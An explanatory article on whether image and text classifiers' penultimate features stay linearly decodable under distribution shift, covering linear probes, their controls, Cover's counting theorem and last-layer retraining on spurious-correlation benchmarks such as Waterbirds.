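# Linear separability of shifted features when the classifier fails

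## What it means for shifted features to stay separable

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Classifiers tend to make more errors under shift, sometimes many more. Around 2022, several research groups reported that a large part of this increase can come from the network's last layer alone. They kept all the earlier layers fixed and fitted a new linear classifier to their features, using labelled examples of the new data. The new classifier got right many of the inputs the original got wrong. Researchers often describe such shifted features as still "linearly separable", a phrase that covers at least two different properties.

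### Encoder, head and decision boundary

A classification network consists of an encoder and a head. The encoder, which many papers call the backbone or feature extractor, is every layer except the last. It turns an input into a vector of numbers, often a few hundred or a few thousand long, called the penultimate features. The head is the last layer, and it computes a score for each class. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) writes these scores as Wh + b, where h is the feature vector, W holds one row of weights per class, and b holds one constant, the bias, per class.

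The softmax function converts the scores o into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(oᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(oⱼ). It keeps the scores in order, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, so the class with the highest score also gets the highest probability and the predicted class depends on the linear scores alone. The decision boundary between classes 1 and 2 is the set of feature vectors for which the two scores tie:

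(w₁ − w₂)·h + (b₁ − b₂) = 0

This is the equation of a hyperplane, the many-dimensional equivalent of a straight line. The weights set its orientation and the biases set its position. Training on the original data fixes both.

Predictive entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are: H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. With two classes, a 50/50 split has an entropy of 0.69 nats and a 99/1 split has 0.06. Entropy is therefore highest on the boundary and falls as a feature vector moves away from it on either side. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) found that on artificially degraded photographs, predictions with lower entropy were wrong less often, and entropy rose as the damage got worse. A confident prediction can still be wrong, as some are in the worked example below.

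### Three kinds of shift

A model is trained on data from the source distribution and tested on data from the target distribution. Researchers can't draw useful conclusions about the target from the source without assuming something about how the two are related. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme case in which the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. No method could detect the swap from the pictures. Most research deals with milder shifts, in which an object keeps its label but its appearance or surroundings change.

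One such shift breaks a spurious correlation. The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto landscape photographs, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The bird is the core feature, which defines the class, and the background is a spurious feature, which is only correlated with the class in the training data. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports that bird and background match in 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, about 95%. A model that relies on the background will look accurate until somebody tests it on waterbirds over land.

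A second kind of shift introduces a new domain, in which the data have the same classes but a different style or origin. The PACS dataset contains photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the usual test, which trains on three of these domains and evaluates on the fourth. Accuracy varies a good deal with the domain left out. In the benchmark figures that *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) reproduces, empirical risk minimization (ERM), ordinary training that minimizes average training loss, reaches 97.2% accuracy on unseen photos and 79.3% on unseen sketches.

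The remaining kind of shift is image corruption, which degrades the input. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 algorithmic corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The corruptions fall into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression), and each corruption has five severity levels. Their protocol evaluates networks on the corrupted images and discourages training on them. Unlike the other shifts, corruption can do some of its damage in the image itself, before any layer of the network processes it. Heavy fog, for example, can hide the object.

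Real deployments mix these shifts. *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (Shi, Torr and colleagues, 2022) mentions medical models trained on data from European hospitals and deployed in Asia, where both the imaging equipment and the patients differ.

### Strict separability and linear decodability

In geometry, two sets of points are linearly separable if some hyperplane has all of one set on one side and all of the other set on the other. For a sample of feature vectors, this is strict separability, and a single stray point can break it. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, study a measure that shows how demanding this condition is. Among the half-spaces that contain every point of a chosen class, they find the one that contains the fewest points of other classes. The measure is 1 minus the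 ratio of that number to the size of the chosen class. If two classes have 100 points each and the best such half-space contains 30 points of the other class, the measure is 0.70, although the same half-space classifies 170 of the 200 points (85%) correctly. Wei and colleagues prove that the measure never exceeds the accuracy of the best linear classifier on the sample, and that the two are equal only when the separation is complete.

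Most work on neural networks uses "separable" more loosely. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a network's frozen features to measure what it can recover from them. They reported that "linear separability" increases with depth, but they measured the probe's error on validation images. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, that error fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block of layers. Features are hardly separable in the geometric sense if a linear classifier still fails on almost a third of images. "Linearly decodable" is a better term for what a probe measures. It means that a linear classifier fitted on some labelled examples is accurate on fresh ones. Decodability comes in degrees, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses,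 and it depends partly on how much data the decoder needs.

Strict separability and high probe accuracy on new inputs do not guarantee each other. With 2,048 features, a hyperplane can split almost any 2,049 points by label, even if the labels are random, so strict separability of a small sample may be no evidence that a probe will classify new inputs correctly. Conversely, a probe can be 98% accurate on large samples that no hyperplane splits perfectly.

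A class can also be present in the features without being linearly decodable. If four tight clusters sit at the corners of a square, with each class on two opposite corners, a point's position determines its class exactly, but any straight line misclassifies at least one cluster. So when a linear probe fails, the classes may have mixed, or they may be separable only by a nonlinear boundary.

### Offset, rotation and overlap

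A small example shows how a head can fail on shifted features. Suppose two equally common classes have two-dimensional Gaussian features with variance 1 in every direction. The mean is (2, 0) for the positive class and (−2, 0) for the negative class. The source head predicts the class from the sign of the first coordinate, so its boundary is the vertical axis.

The error of any straight boundary follows from its distance to the two means. Along the direction perpendicular to the boundary, each cloud is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation 1. If a class mean lies at distance d on the correct side, the share of that class on the wrong side is Φ(−d), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The total error is the average over the two classes. Fang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *Pivotal Estimation of Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions*,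 state the general formula and the best error that any rule can reach, Φ(−Δ/2), where Δ is the distance between the means when the variance is 1. The best boundary runs halfway between the means, perpendicular to the line that joins them.

On the source data, both means lie 2 units from the boundary, so the error is Φ(−2) = 2.28%. The means are 4 units apart, so the best possible error is also Φ(−2) and the head is optimal.

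In the offset case, both means move by (1.5, 0), to (3.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0). The positive mean is now 3.5 units from the old boundary and the negative mean only 0.5, so the head's error is ½[Φ(−3.5) + Φ(−0.5)] = ½(0.02% + 30.85%) = 15.44%. The means are still 4 apart, so the best new boundary, the vertical line x = 1.5, has an error of 2.28%, and only the bias has to change to reach it. Nearly all the head's mistakes are negative points that it classifies as positive, and some of them are confident. If the head's probabilities were well calibrated on the source data, it would assign the positive class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−4x)), where x is the first coordinate. About 6.7% of the negative class now lies beyond x = 1, where that probability is at least 98% and the entropy is at most 0.09 nats.

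In the rotation case, the means turn by 60 degrees about the origin, to (1, 1.73) and (−1, −1.73). Each is now 1 unit from the old boundary, so the head's error is Φ(−1) = 15.87%. The best new line also turns by 60 degrees and has an error of 2.28%. Sliding the old line left or right would not help, because it already sits midway between the two means along the first coordinate. The second coordinate, which was pure noise on the source data and has zero weight in the head, now carries most of the difference between the classes. A 90-degree turn would raise the head's error to 50%. A 180-degree turn swaps the classes, as in the cat-and-dog case. The cloud of unlabelled points is then identical to the source cloud, and the head's error is 97.72%, while a line fitted with labels would have an error of 2.28%.

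In the overlap case, the means move towards each other, to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the head's error is Φ(−1) = 15.87%. This is also the lowest possible error now that the means are 2 apart, so the old line is already the best one. Doubling the standard deviation of both clouds while leaving the means at (2, 0) and (−2, 0) would have the same effect, and is perhaps the more natural picture of noise in an image.

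| Case | Class means | Source head's error | Best line's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | (2, 0), (−2, 0) | 2.28% | 2.28% | 0 |
| Offset | (3.5, 0), (−0.5, 0) | 15.44% | 2.28% | 13.16 points |
| Rotation | (1, 1.73), (−1, −1.73) | 15.87% | 2.28% | 13.59 points |
| Overlap | (1, 0), (−1, 0) | 15.87% | 15.87% | 0 |

The head's accuracy alone does not distinguish rotation from overlap, and it barely distinguishes either from offset. Fitting a new line distinguishes overlap from the other two. Practical cases will usually combine these shifts. If the means shrink as in the overlap case and then move by 1.5, the old head misclassifies about 35% of examples, and a new line reduces that error by about 19 percentage points.

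### Recoverable and remaining error

The last two columns of the table suggest a way to split the error of any network under shift:

target error of the source head = (target error of the source head − target error of a target probe) + target error of a target probe

A target probe is a linear probe that researchers train with labels from the target distribution, which a deployed model would not have. The term in brackets is the recoverable error, the part that can be removed by changing only the head. The last term is the remaining error. The identity holds by arithmetic for any probe, so the useful information is in the sizes of the two parts.

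Shi and colleagues call the same quantity "linear head bias", and one of their experiments shows how much the split can add to a plain accuracy figure. Each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph. In the source data a 0 always appears with a car and a 1 with a plane, while in the target data the pairing is random and the head has to classify the photograph. Target error was 49.3% for an encoder from ordinary supervised training and 49.7% for one from SimCLR, a method that trains without labels, so both did about as well as guessing. A new head cut the error by 0.8 points to 48.5% for the supervised network, and by 35.5 points to 14.2% for SimCLR. Although the two networks started with similar error, almost all of the supervised network's error came from features from which a linear head could not recover the class.

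Remaining error includes mistakes that the model made before any shift, like the 2.28% in the example, so shift does not cause all of it. A probe fitted to limited labels will also do somewhat worse than the best possible head, which makes the recoverable part look too small. The estimate can even be negative, as it was (by 0.3 points) when Shi and colleagues scored the supervised network on the digit. The split also covers only the penultimate features. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that earlier layers often work better under shift. When they do, some of the remaining error comes from the encoder losing class structure that its earlier layers had.

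Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, asked whether networks fail under shift because they learn the wrong features, or because they learn good features but don't find the linear predictor on top of them that generalizes best. In terms of the identity, the question is what share of the target error is recoverable, and whether that share differs between a broken correlation, a new domain and a corrupted image. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) applies the same reasoning to networks trained on data scattered unevenly over many devices: if a probe succeeds where the original head fails, the features contain the class information but the head does not use it effectively.

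Whether shifted features stay separable matters for adapting a model without labels. Methods such as entropy minimization, which adjusts a network to make its predictions more confident, have to rely on whatever grouping of the classes survives in the features. If a new head removes most of the error, such a grouping may well exist, though the 180-degree rotation shows that unlabelled data need not reveal which group is which class. If most of the error remains, making the predictions more confident may only reinforce the mistakes.

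## How linear probes measure separability and what inflates the result

The split of target error into a recoverable part and a remaining part is only as reliable as the target probe used to estimate it. If something inflates the probe's score, mixed classes look separable.

### The procedure

Fitting and scoring a target probe takes five steps:

1. Freeze the encoder, so that fitting the probe can't change the features.
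2. Run the labelled target examples through the encoder and store their penultimate features.
3. Divide the stored examples at random into a fitting set and a test set.
4. Fit a regularized logistic regression to the fitting set.
5. Record its accuracy on the test set.

Maracani, Camoriano and colleagues (2023), in *Key Design Choices for Double-Transfer in Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, probed 500 pretrained image models this way, with 80% of each domain's images for fitting and 20% for testing. The logistic regression has the same form as the network's own head, a softmax over the scores Wh + b. The fit minimizes

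−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + λ‖W‖²

where n is the number of fitted examples, p(yᵢ | hᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct class of example i, and ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Without that penalty the loss has no minimum when the fitting set is strictly separable, because scaling up the weights and bias of a separating hyperplane always lowers it. The value of λ has to come from within the fitting set, for instance by setting part of it aside. Anyone who picks the λ with the best test accuracy has in effect fitted the probe to the test set.

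Small test sets make the score noisy. In *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023) had only 359 human-labelled positive and negative tweets, so they fitted probes to 300 and tested on the other 59. At an accuracy of 86%, the standard error on 59 examples is about 4.5 points, so they averaged over 50 random splits. Averaging reduces the noise from how the tweets were split, but not from which 359 tweets were in the sample.

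### Four choices of fitting data

What a probe's score means depends on the labelled data that went into the fit.

| Fitting data | Question that accuracy under shift answers |
|---|---|
| Target only | Can any linear classifier recover the class from the target features? |
| Source and target together | Can a single head handle the target while it also fits the source? |
| Held-out set with equal numbers from every subgroup | Can a head use the core feature once the spurious one no longer predicts the class? |
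| Source only | How well does a boundary fitted to the source carry over? |

The source-only probe is a useful baseline for the target probe because the two differ only in their training data, whereas the network's original head also differs in how it was fitted. Vargas and colleagues ran both probes on the language model GPT-2, using a large set of tweets with labels inferred from emoticons as the source and the 359 hand-labelled tweets as the target. On GPT-2's pretrained features, the source-only probe classified 78.7% of the target tweets correctly and the target probe 86.3%, so 7.6 percentage points of the 21.3% error were recoverable.

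Training the whole network on 20,000 of the emoticon tweets gave a different result. The network's own head scored 84.1% on the target and a target probe on the same encoder scored 84.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Judging from 300 labels, a better boundary would have fixed almost none of that network's errors. More labels might change this conclusion somewhat, since going from 100 to 300 raised the accuracy of probes on the pretrained features by roughly 8% in relative terms.

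Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted their probes to source and target examples together. If such a probe does well on both, one head can work for both distributions, which a target-only probe can't establish. But the two domains may not share a boundary in the ordinary sense, because a joint head can correct an offset between them as long as the features reveal which domain an input came from. Suppose one coordinate of the features is 0 for every source input and 1 for every target input. The head's weight on that coordinate adds a constant to the score of target inputs only, which moves the boundary for the target and leaves it in place for the source.

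The group-balanced set suits broken correlations, where the shift changes how common each subgroup is but not what its members look like. Kirichenko and colleagues use this design on Waterbirds, with equal numbers of waterbirds on land and water backgrounds. It requires enough labelled examples of the rare subgroups but no data from a new domain. A good result doesn't show how well the head would do on a new domain.

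### Why separating the fitted points proves little

All four designs score the probe on fresh examples. Accuracy on the fitted examples would be worth little, because a hyperplane in a space with many dimensions can separate almost anything. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, set out how much it can separate. Take N points in d dimensions in general position, which means that no hyperplane contains more than d of them. There are 2ᴺ ways to label the points with two classes. The number of labellings that some hyperplane separates perfectly is

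L(N, d) = 2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Cover counted hyperplanes through the origin, for which the sum stops at d − 1. A free bias is worth one extra dimension.

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. Suppose a hyperplane separates a labelling of N points, and a new point is added. If a separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so the old labelling extends to two separable ones. If not, it extends to only one. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so of the L(N, d) separable labellings, L(N, d−1) extend to two. Therefore L(N+1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d−1), and applying this rule repeatedly gives the sum in Cover's theorem.

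In two dimensions, a linear probe can produce all 8 labellings of three points and 14 of the 16 labellings of four. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are those that put opposite corners in the same class. With six points, the probe can produce 32 of the 64 labellings.

Dividing L(N, d) by 2ᴺ gives the share of labellings that are separable, which equals the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most d heads. With 2,048 features, every labelling of up to 2,049 points is separable, and so are half the labellings of 4,098 points. The share drops sharply around that halfway point, from about 99.9% at 3,900 points to about 0.1% at 4,300. Cover described this as a capacity of two random patterns per adjustable weight.

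Perfectly separating 2,000 fitted examples is no evidence that the encoder keeps the classes apart. Vargas and colleagues fitted a sentiment probe to GPT-2 with random weights. The probe reached 85.7% accuracy on the 300 tweets used for fitting but 57.8% on the rest, where guessing gives about 50%. Even the smallest GPT-2 has 768 features, more than the number of fitted tweets, so fitting the probe for longer could probably have raised the 85.7% to 100% without improving accuracy on new tweets.

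Cover also asked when a separable training set determines the class of a new point. He called a point ambiguous if some of the separating hyperplanes put it in one class and some in the other. For randomly labelled points that happen to be separable, the chance that a new point is ambiguous is L(N, d−1)/L(N, d). This is about 97.5% with 2,048 features and 4,098 points, and still about 11% with 20,480 points. Probes fitted to a few hundred labels nevertheless often work in practice. One reason is that real data show what Cover called "bunching according to category", which he left out of his analysis. Good accuracy on new points from few labels is evidence of this bunching.

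Real features also tend to violate the assumption of general position. In *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) point out that the assumption usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures, and they prove that fewer labellings are then separable. If the 2,048 features of an encoder varied in only 200 directions, half of all labellings would already be inseparable at about 400 points. Perfect separation of a few thousand fitted examples would then be informative, but only if the effective dimension were known. Held-out accuracy can be interpreted without knowing it, so it is the number to use.

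### Controls

A probe can score well on held-out data because of the raw input or the probe itself, rather than anything the encoder learned. The simplest check is to run the same probe on an encoder that has not learned the task. Vargas and colleagues ran this check on a second question, whether a tweet came from the emoticon set or the hand-labelled set. They fitted probes to 200 tweets from each set and tested them on 319 others.

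| Probe task | Random GPT-2 features | Pretrained GPT-2 features | Gain from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which set a tweet belongs to | 86.9% | 91.4% | 4.5 points |
| Sentiment (hand-labelled tweets) | 57.8% | 86.3% | 28.5 points |

A probe on pretrained GPT-2 scores higher at identifying the source of a tweet than its sentiment, but the sentiment score owes far more to training. A probe can identify the source almost as well from a network with random weights, presumably because the two sets differ so much in topic and wording that any reasonably rich function of the text preserves the difference. The 86.9% score also shows how easily features can reveal the domain of an input, information that a joint head needs to correct an offset. For a network fine-tuned on source data, the equivalent check is to probe the pretrained encoder before fine-tuning, as Rosenfeld and colleagues did.

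Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much of a probe's accuracy can come from memorization. Their probes used features from the language model ELMo to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing the word and remembering its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

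A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The probes did about equally well on the real task, but the nonlinear one could have got most of its score by memorizing words. Limiting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10, so that it could use only ten directions in the features, lowered its score by 0.2 points on the real task and 7.2 on the control. Dropout, the usual way to regularize probes at the time, didn't reliably help the nonlinear ones.

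The random tags can reveal memorization by the probe because they belong to words, not to single examples. If every example had its own random label, no probe could beat chance on held-out data. Such a control would still catch a leak between the fitting and test sets, or a score that comes from something other than the features' content. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used a control of this sort on networks that track the parity of a sequence, giving each sequence the labels of another one. Accuracy dropped from almost 100% to 50%. In image datasets, a patient or product that appears in many pictures could play the same role as a recurring word, and a random split would let a probe score higher by recognizing it.

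The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as the check on probe accuracy, but its interpretation is disputed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) rejects the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe, because the features may themselves encode what the control task needs, such as the identity of the word. Hewitt and Liang's own results support this objection. The same linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 on ELMo's first layer and 31.4 on its second, although its real-task accuracy was slightly higher on the first (97.2% against 96.6%). Since the probe was the same, the first layer must make words easier to recognize. Ranking layers by small differences in probe accuracy can therefore be misleading.

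A nonlinear probe can test whether classes that a linear probe fails to separate have mixed. If a small network fitted to the same features does much better on held-out examples, the classes are still distinct, but the boundary between them is curved. A modest gain is hard to interpret because of the nonlinear probe's extra capacity, which Hewitt and Liang measured. Close agreement between the two probes is easier to interpret. In *Refit the Probe*, adding a hidden layer raised one score only from 0.961 to 0.969, so the linear probe had missed little.

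Some measures of class structure require almost no fitting. Maracani and colleagues averaged the feature vectors of each class and assigned new examples to the class with the nearest average. Nearest-neighbour label purity requires no fitting. It is the share of an example's k nearest neighbours in feature space that have the same label as the example, averaged over all examples. With two equally common classes, a purity of 50% is chance level, and 100% means that every neighbour has the same label as its example.

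Purity can be much higher or much lower than probe accuracy. If tight clusters sit on the corners of a square and opposite corners share a class, purity is close to 100% while the best line gets 75%. The reverse happens if 2,046 coordinates of pure noise are added to the two Gaussian classes of the worked example, whose means are 4 units apart. A linear probe with enough labels can still approach 97.7% accuracy, but with a few thousand points purity would be roughly 60%, because distances now consist almost entirely of noise. Low purity alone therefore doesn't show that the classes overlap.

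### What a good probe score leaves open

Even a probe that passes these controls doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds to make its decisions. In the rotation example, a target probe would rely mostly on a coordinate that the source head ignores. Finding such unused information is the purpose of the probe when measuring recoverable error.

A linear probe that scores well when fitted only on the target domain doesn't show that one linear classifier would work for both source and target. Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted a separate linear classifier to each domain and compared the classifiers' weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. On PACS the average was between 0.78 and 0.86, depending on which domain they left out when training the encoder. On VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, it was between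 0.20 and 0.44. Rescaling each domain's features to have the same covariance raised the VLCS averages to between 0.59 and 0.72, so differences in covariance caused part of the disagreement. Noise may have caused another part, because many domains had fewer examples than features, which is too few to determine the best direction well.

A target probe's success doesn't show that the same boundary could be found without labels. Maracani and colleagues tested a method that adjusts only the classifier and leaves the encoder unchanged. It starts from the average feature vector of each source class and uses a clustering algorithm to shift these averages to fit the unlabelled target features. Across 59 models and 74 pairs of domains, it beat a source-only probe by 4.2 points on average but did worse in 21% of cases. No method of this kind could detect the 180-degree rotation.

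## Retraining the last layer when a spurious correlation breaks

Much of the evidence that a failing classifier can still have usable features comes from broken spurious correlations, where subgroups (combinations of class and spurious attribute) that were rare in training become common. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird over land. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any subgroup.

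### What biased models still encode

Kirichenko and colleagues trained ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s on several versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird. They tested each model on ordinary test images and on birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
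| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Models trained with a stronger correlation did worse on birds over the wrong background. On grey backgrounds, they all scored within two points of the model trained only on grey backgrounds.

In this test, the original head, without refitting, classified most birds correctly once nothing in the image pointed to the other class. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a model's score for a Waterbirds image is roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The model therefore misclassifies a waterbird over land when the background contributes more to the score than the bird does, which can happen even if the features encode the bird clearly.

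These networks started from ImageNet weights, so they may have had good bird features before they trained on Waterbirds. The Dominoes tests avoid this problem because their networks started without pretraining. Each Dominoes image stacks two pictures. The top half is a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to classify. The bottom half, which is harder to classify, is a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The bottom half defines the class, and the digit on top is the spurious feature. Harshay Shah and co-workers reported in 2020 that networks trained on such images rely entirely on the easy half, a tendency they called extreme simplicity bias.

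Kirichenko and colleagues reproduced that result. When the two halves agreed in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0%. They then checked the last convolutional layer's features by fitting a logistic regression to them on a group-balanced set and testing it on other images. Blanking out the top half would have been a poor test, because an empty half resembles a 1, which has fewer white pixels than a 0.

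The probe recovered the core feature with high accuracy for the 7s and 9s and for the clothes, even though the networks' own heads had misclassified every image in the worst group. When the halves agreed in 99% or 95% of training images, the probe came close to a network trained on the bottom halves alone for all three kinds of image. It fell well short only for cars and trucks at 100% correlation, where the core feature is hardest to learn and the network can fit every training image without it. So the earlier simplicity-bias result holds for these networks' predictions, but for their features only in the most extreme case. However, in 2020 Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen had found synthetic datasets on which networks failed to represent some predictive features.

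### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues turned the decoding test into a method called deep feature reweighting. They train a network with ERM on all the training data, without correcting for the imbalance. They then discard the head, freeze the encoder and fit a new head by logistic regression on a small set with the same number of examples from each group. To build this set, they keep every validation example from the smallest group and draw the same number from each of the other groups.

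On Waterbirds this leaves about 530 images for 2,048 features, so the penalty on the weights matters a great deal. The method uses an ℓ1 penalty, the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero, and it averages the heads from ten random balanced subsets. The examples have to be new to the encoder because an ERM network usually fits almost every training example, including those from the rare groups, so its training features make those groups look easier to classify than they are. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing training data gave clearly worse results than using held-out data.

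A simplified case shows why retraining on group-balanced data changes the last layer. Suppose the two classes are equally common and the features have two coordinates. One is +1 for a water background and −1 for land, and it matches the class in 95% of training images. The other, c, measures the bird and is normally distributed, with mean +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds and a standard deviation of 0.5. The best classifier for the training data adds the log-odds from the two coordinates, 8c for the bird and ±2.94 (the logarithm of 95/5) for the background. It misclassifies 10.3% of waterbirds on land backgrounds and 0.3% of waterbirds on water backgrounds, or 0.8% of all images. In a group-balanced set, the background carries no information about the class, so the best last layer gives it zero weight and misclassifies 2.28% of every group. This lowers the worst group's error from 10.3%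 but raises the error on data like the training set from 0.8%.

Kirichenko and colleagues found the same trade-off in practice. They used Waterbirds and three other standard benchmarks. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair in photos of celebrities, and gender is the spurious feature because few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and negation words are correlated with contradiction. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and mentions of groups such as women or Muslims are correlated with toxicity. Mean accuracy in the table weights each group by its share of the training data.

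| Dataset | Worst group, ERM head | Worst group, new head | Share of worst-group error removed | Mean accuracy, ERM head to new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 72% | 98.1% to 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 78% | 95.3% to 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 26% | 82.8% to 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 33% | 92.1% to 87.2% |

Retraining the last layer removes about three quarters of the worst group's errors on the image datasets, but only a quarter to a third on the text datasets. Training the entire network for robustness doesn't clearly do better. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the loss of the worst-off group during training and needs group labels for every training example, reached 77.7% worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI and 69.9% on CivilComments. Much of the remaining error on text may come from hard or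 ambiguous examples that no available method handles.

### Background and texture on ImageNet

The benchmarks above have two or three classes and a known spurious feature. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried the method on ImageNet models, where spurious features arise naturally. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, a head fitted to the original images was 92% accurate when the objects appeared on a black background and 86% accurate when they were on random backgrounds from other images. Fitting the head to images with random backgrounds reduced this dependence on the background, and adding original images kept most of the original accuracy.

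Standard ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict, as in a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. In a second experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new last layer on a mixture of ImageNet and Stylized ImageNet, a copy in which style transfer has replaced the original textures. They compared this network with a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on the same mixture. They tested both on ImageNet-C, the corrupted images described earlier, and ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

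| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C | Decisions by shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% | 21.4% |
| New head only | 74.5% | 27.2% | 40.7% | 30.6% |
| Whole network trained on the mixture | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% | 34.7% |

The new head achieved 3.4 of the 3.8 points that full training gained on ImageNet-R, but only 0.9 of the 5.9 points on ImageNet-C. Stylized ImageNet is a different distribution from both test sets, so neither head was a target probe and these figures don't measure recoverable error. They do suggest that stylized training helps on corrupted images mostly by changing the encoder. Even on ImageNet-R, the gains are small compared with an error rate above 70%.

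### Better features or a better head

If ERM already learns the core features, it is unclear what robust training adds. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared ERM with group DRO and with two methods that reweight the training loss by class or by group. On four image datasets and two text datasets, the study measured each network's worst-group accuracy with its own head and with a new head fitted on group-balanced data.

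On Waterbirds, ERM scored 68.8% and group DRO scored 90.6% with their original heads. With new heads, ERM scored 91.1% and group DRO scored 90.0%. Across all the datasets, no robust method beat ERM by more than one or two points once both had new heads. The best group DRO runs gained nothing from a new head, except on a satellite image dataset whose test photos are more recent than its training photos. So robust training seems to give networks a nearly optimal head and features about as good as ERM's.

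Weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training) and early stopping are common ways of limiting reliance on spurious features, and both seem to act mainly on the last layer, or head. On CelebA, a network trained without weight decay did about 5 points worse than the best setting when each network kept its original head, but it did best of all after the head was retrained. Early stopping often helped the original head but made little difference after retraining. Late in training, the head seems to depend more on the spurious feature, while the core feature can still be decoded.

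The network also retains the spurious feature. On Waterbirds, a linear probe predicted the background with a worst-group accuracy of about 91%. Retraining the head therefore requires the bird and the background to occupy directions that a linear head can weight separately, but the encoder doesn't have to discard the background.

As a control for the Waterbirds result, Izmailov and colleagues also fitted a new head to the ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 without first fine-tuning it on Waterbirds. It reached 88.2%, against 92.9% with fine-tuning. ConvNeXt Large, a newer network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet that includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes, scored 94.0% without fine-tuning and 94.3% with it. Waterbirds is therefore good evidence that training on a spurious correlation doesn't destroy existing core features, but weak evidence that networks learn them under those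 conditions.

The other datasets do more to support the second claim. On CelebA, the satellite images and a set of chest X-rays, training on the target task improved the features of every network tested. But on CelebA, a large network without this training still reached 88.3%, against 92.2% for the best network with it. Across dozens of networks, and on every image dataset except the X-rays, better accuracy on data like the training set tended to go with better worst-group accuracy after retraining.

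### Where the gain comes from

A new head fitted on balanced data should improve the worst group, as the two-coordinate example shows. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) reported a result that is harder to explain. They split the training data at random, trained the network on one part and refitted its head on the other, balancing the classes and ignoring the groups. Both parts had the same group imbalance, yet worst-group accuracy rose by up to 17 points over class-balanced training on all the data, a gain they called a "free lunch".

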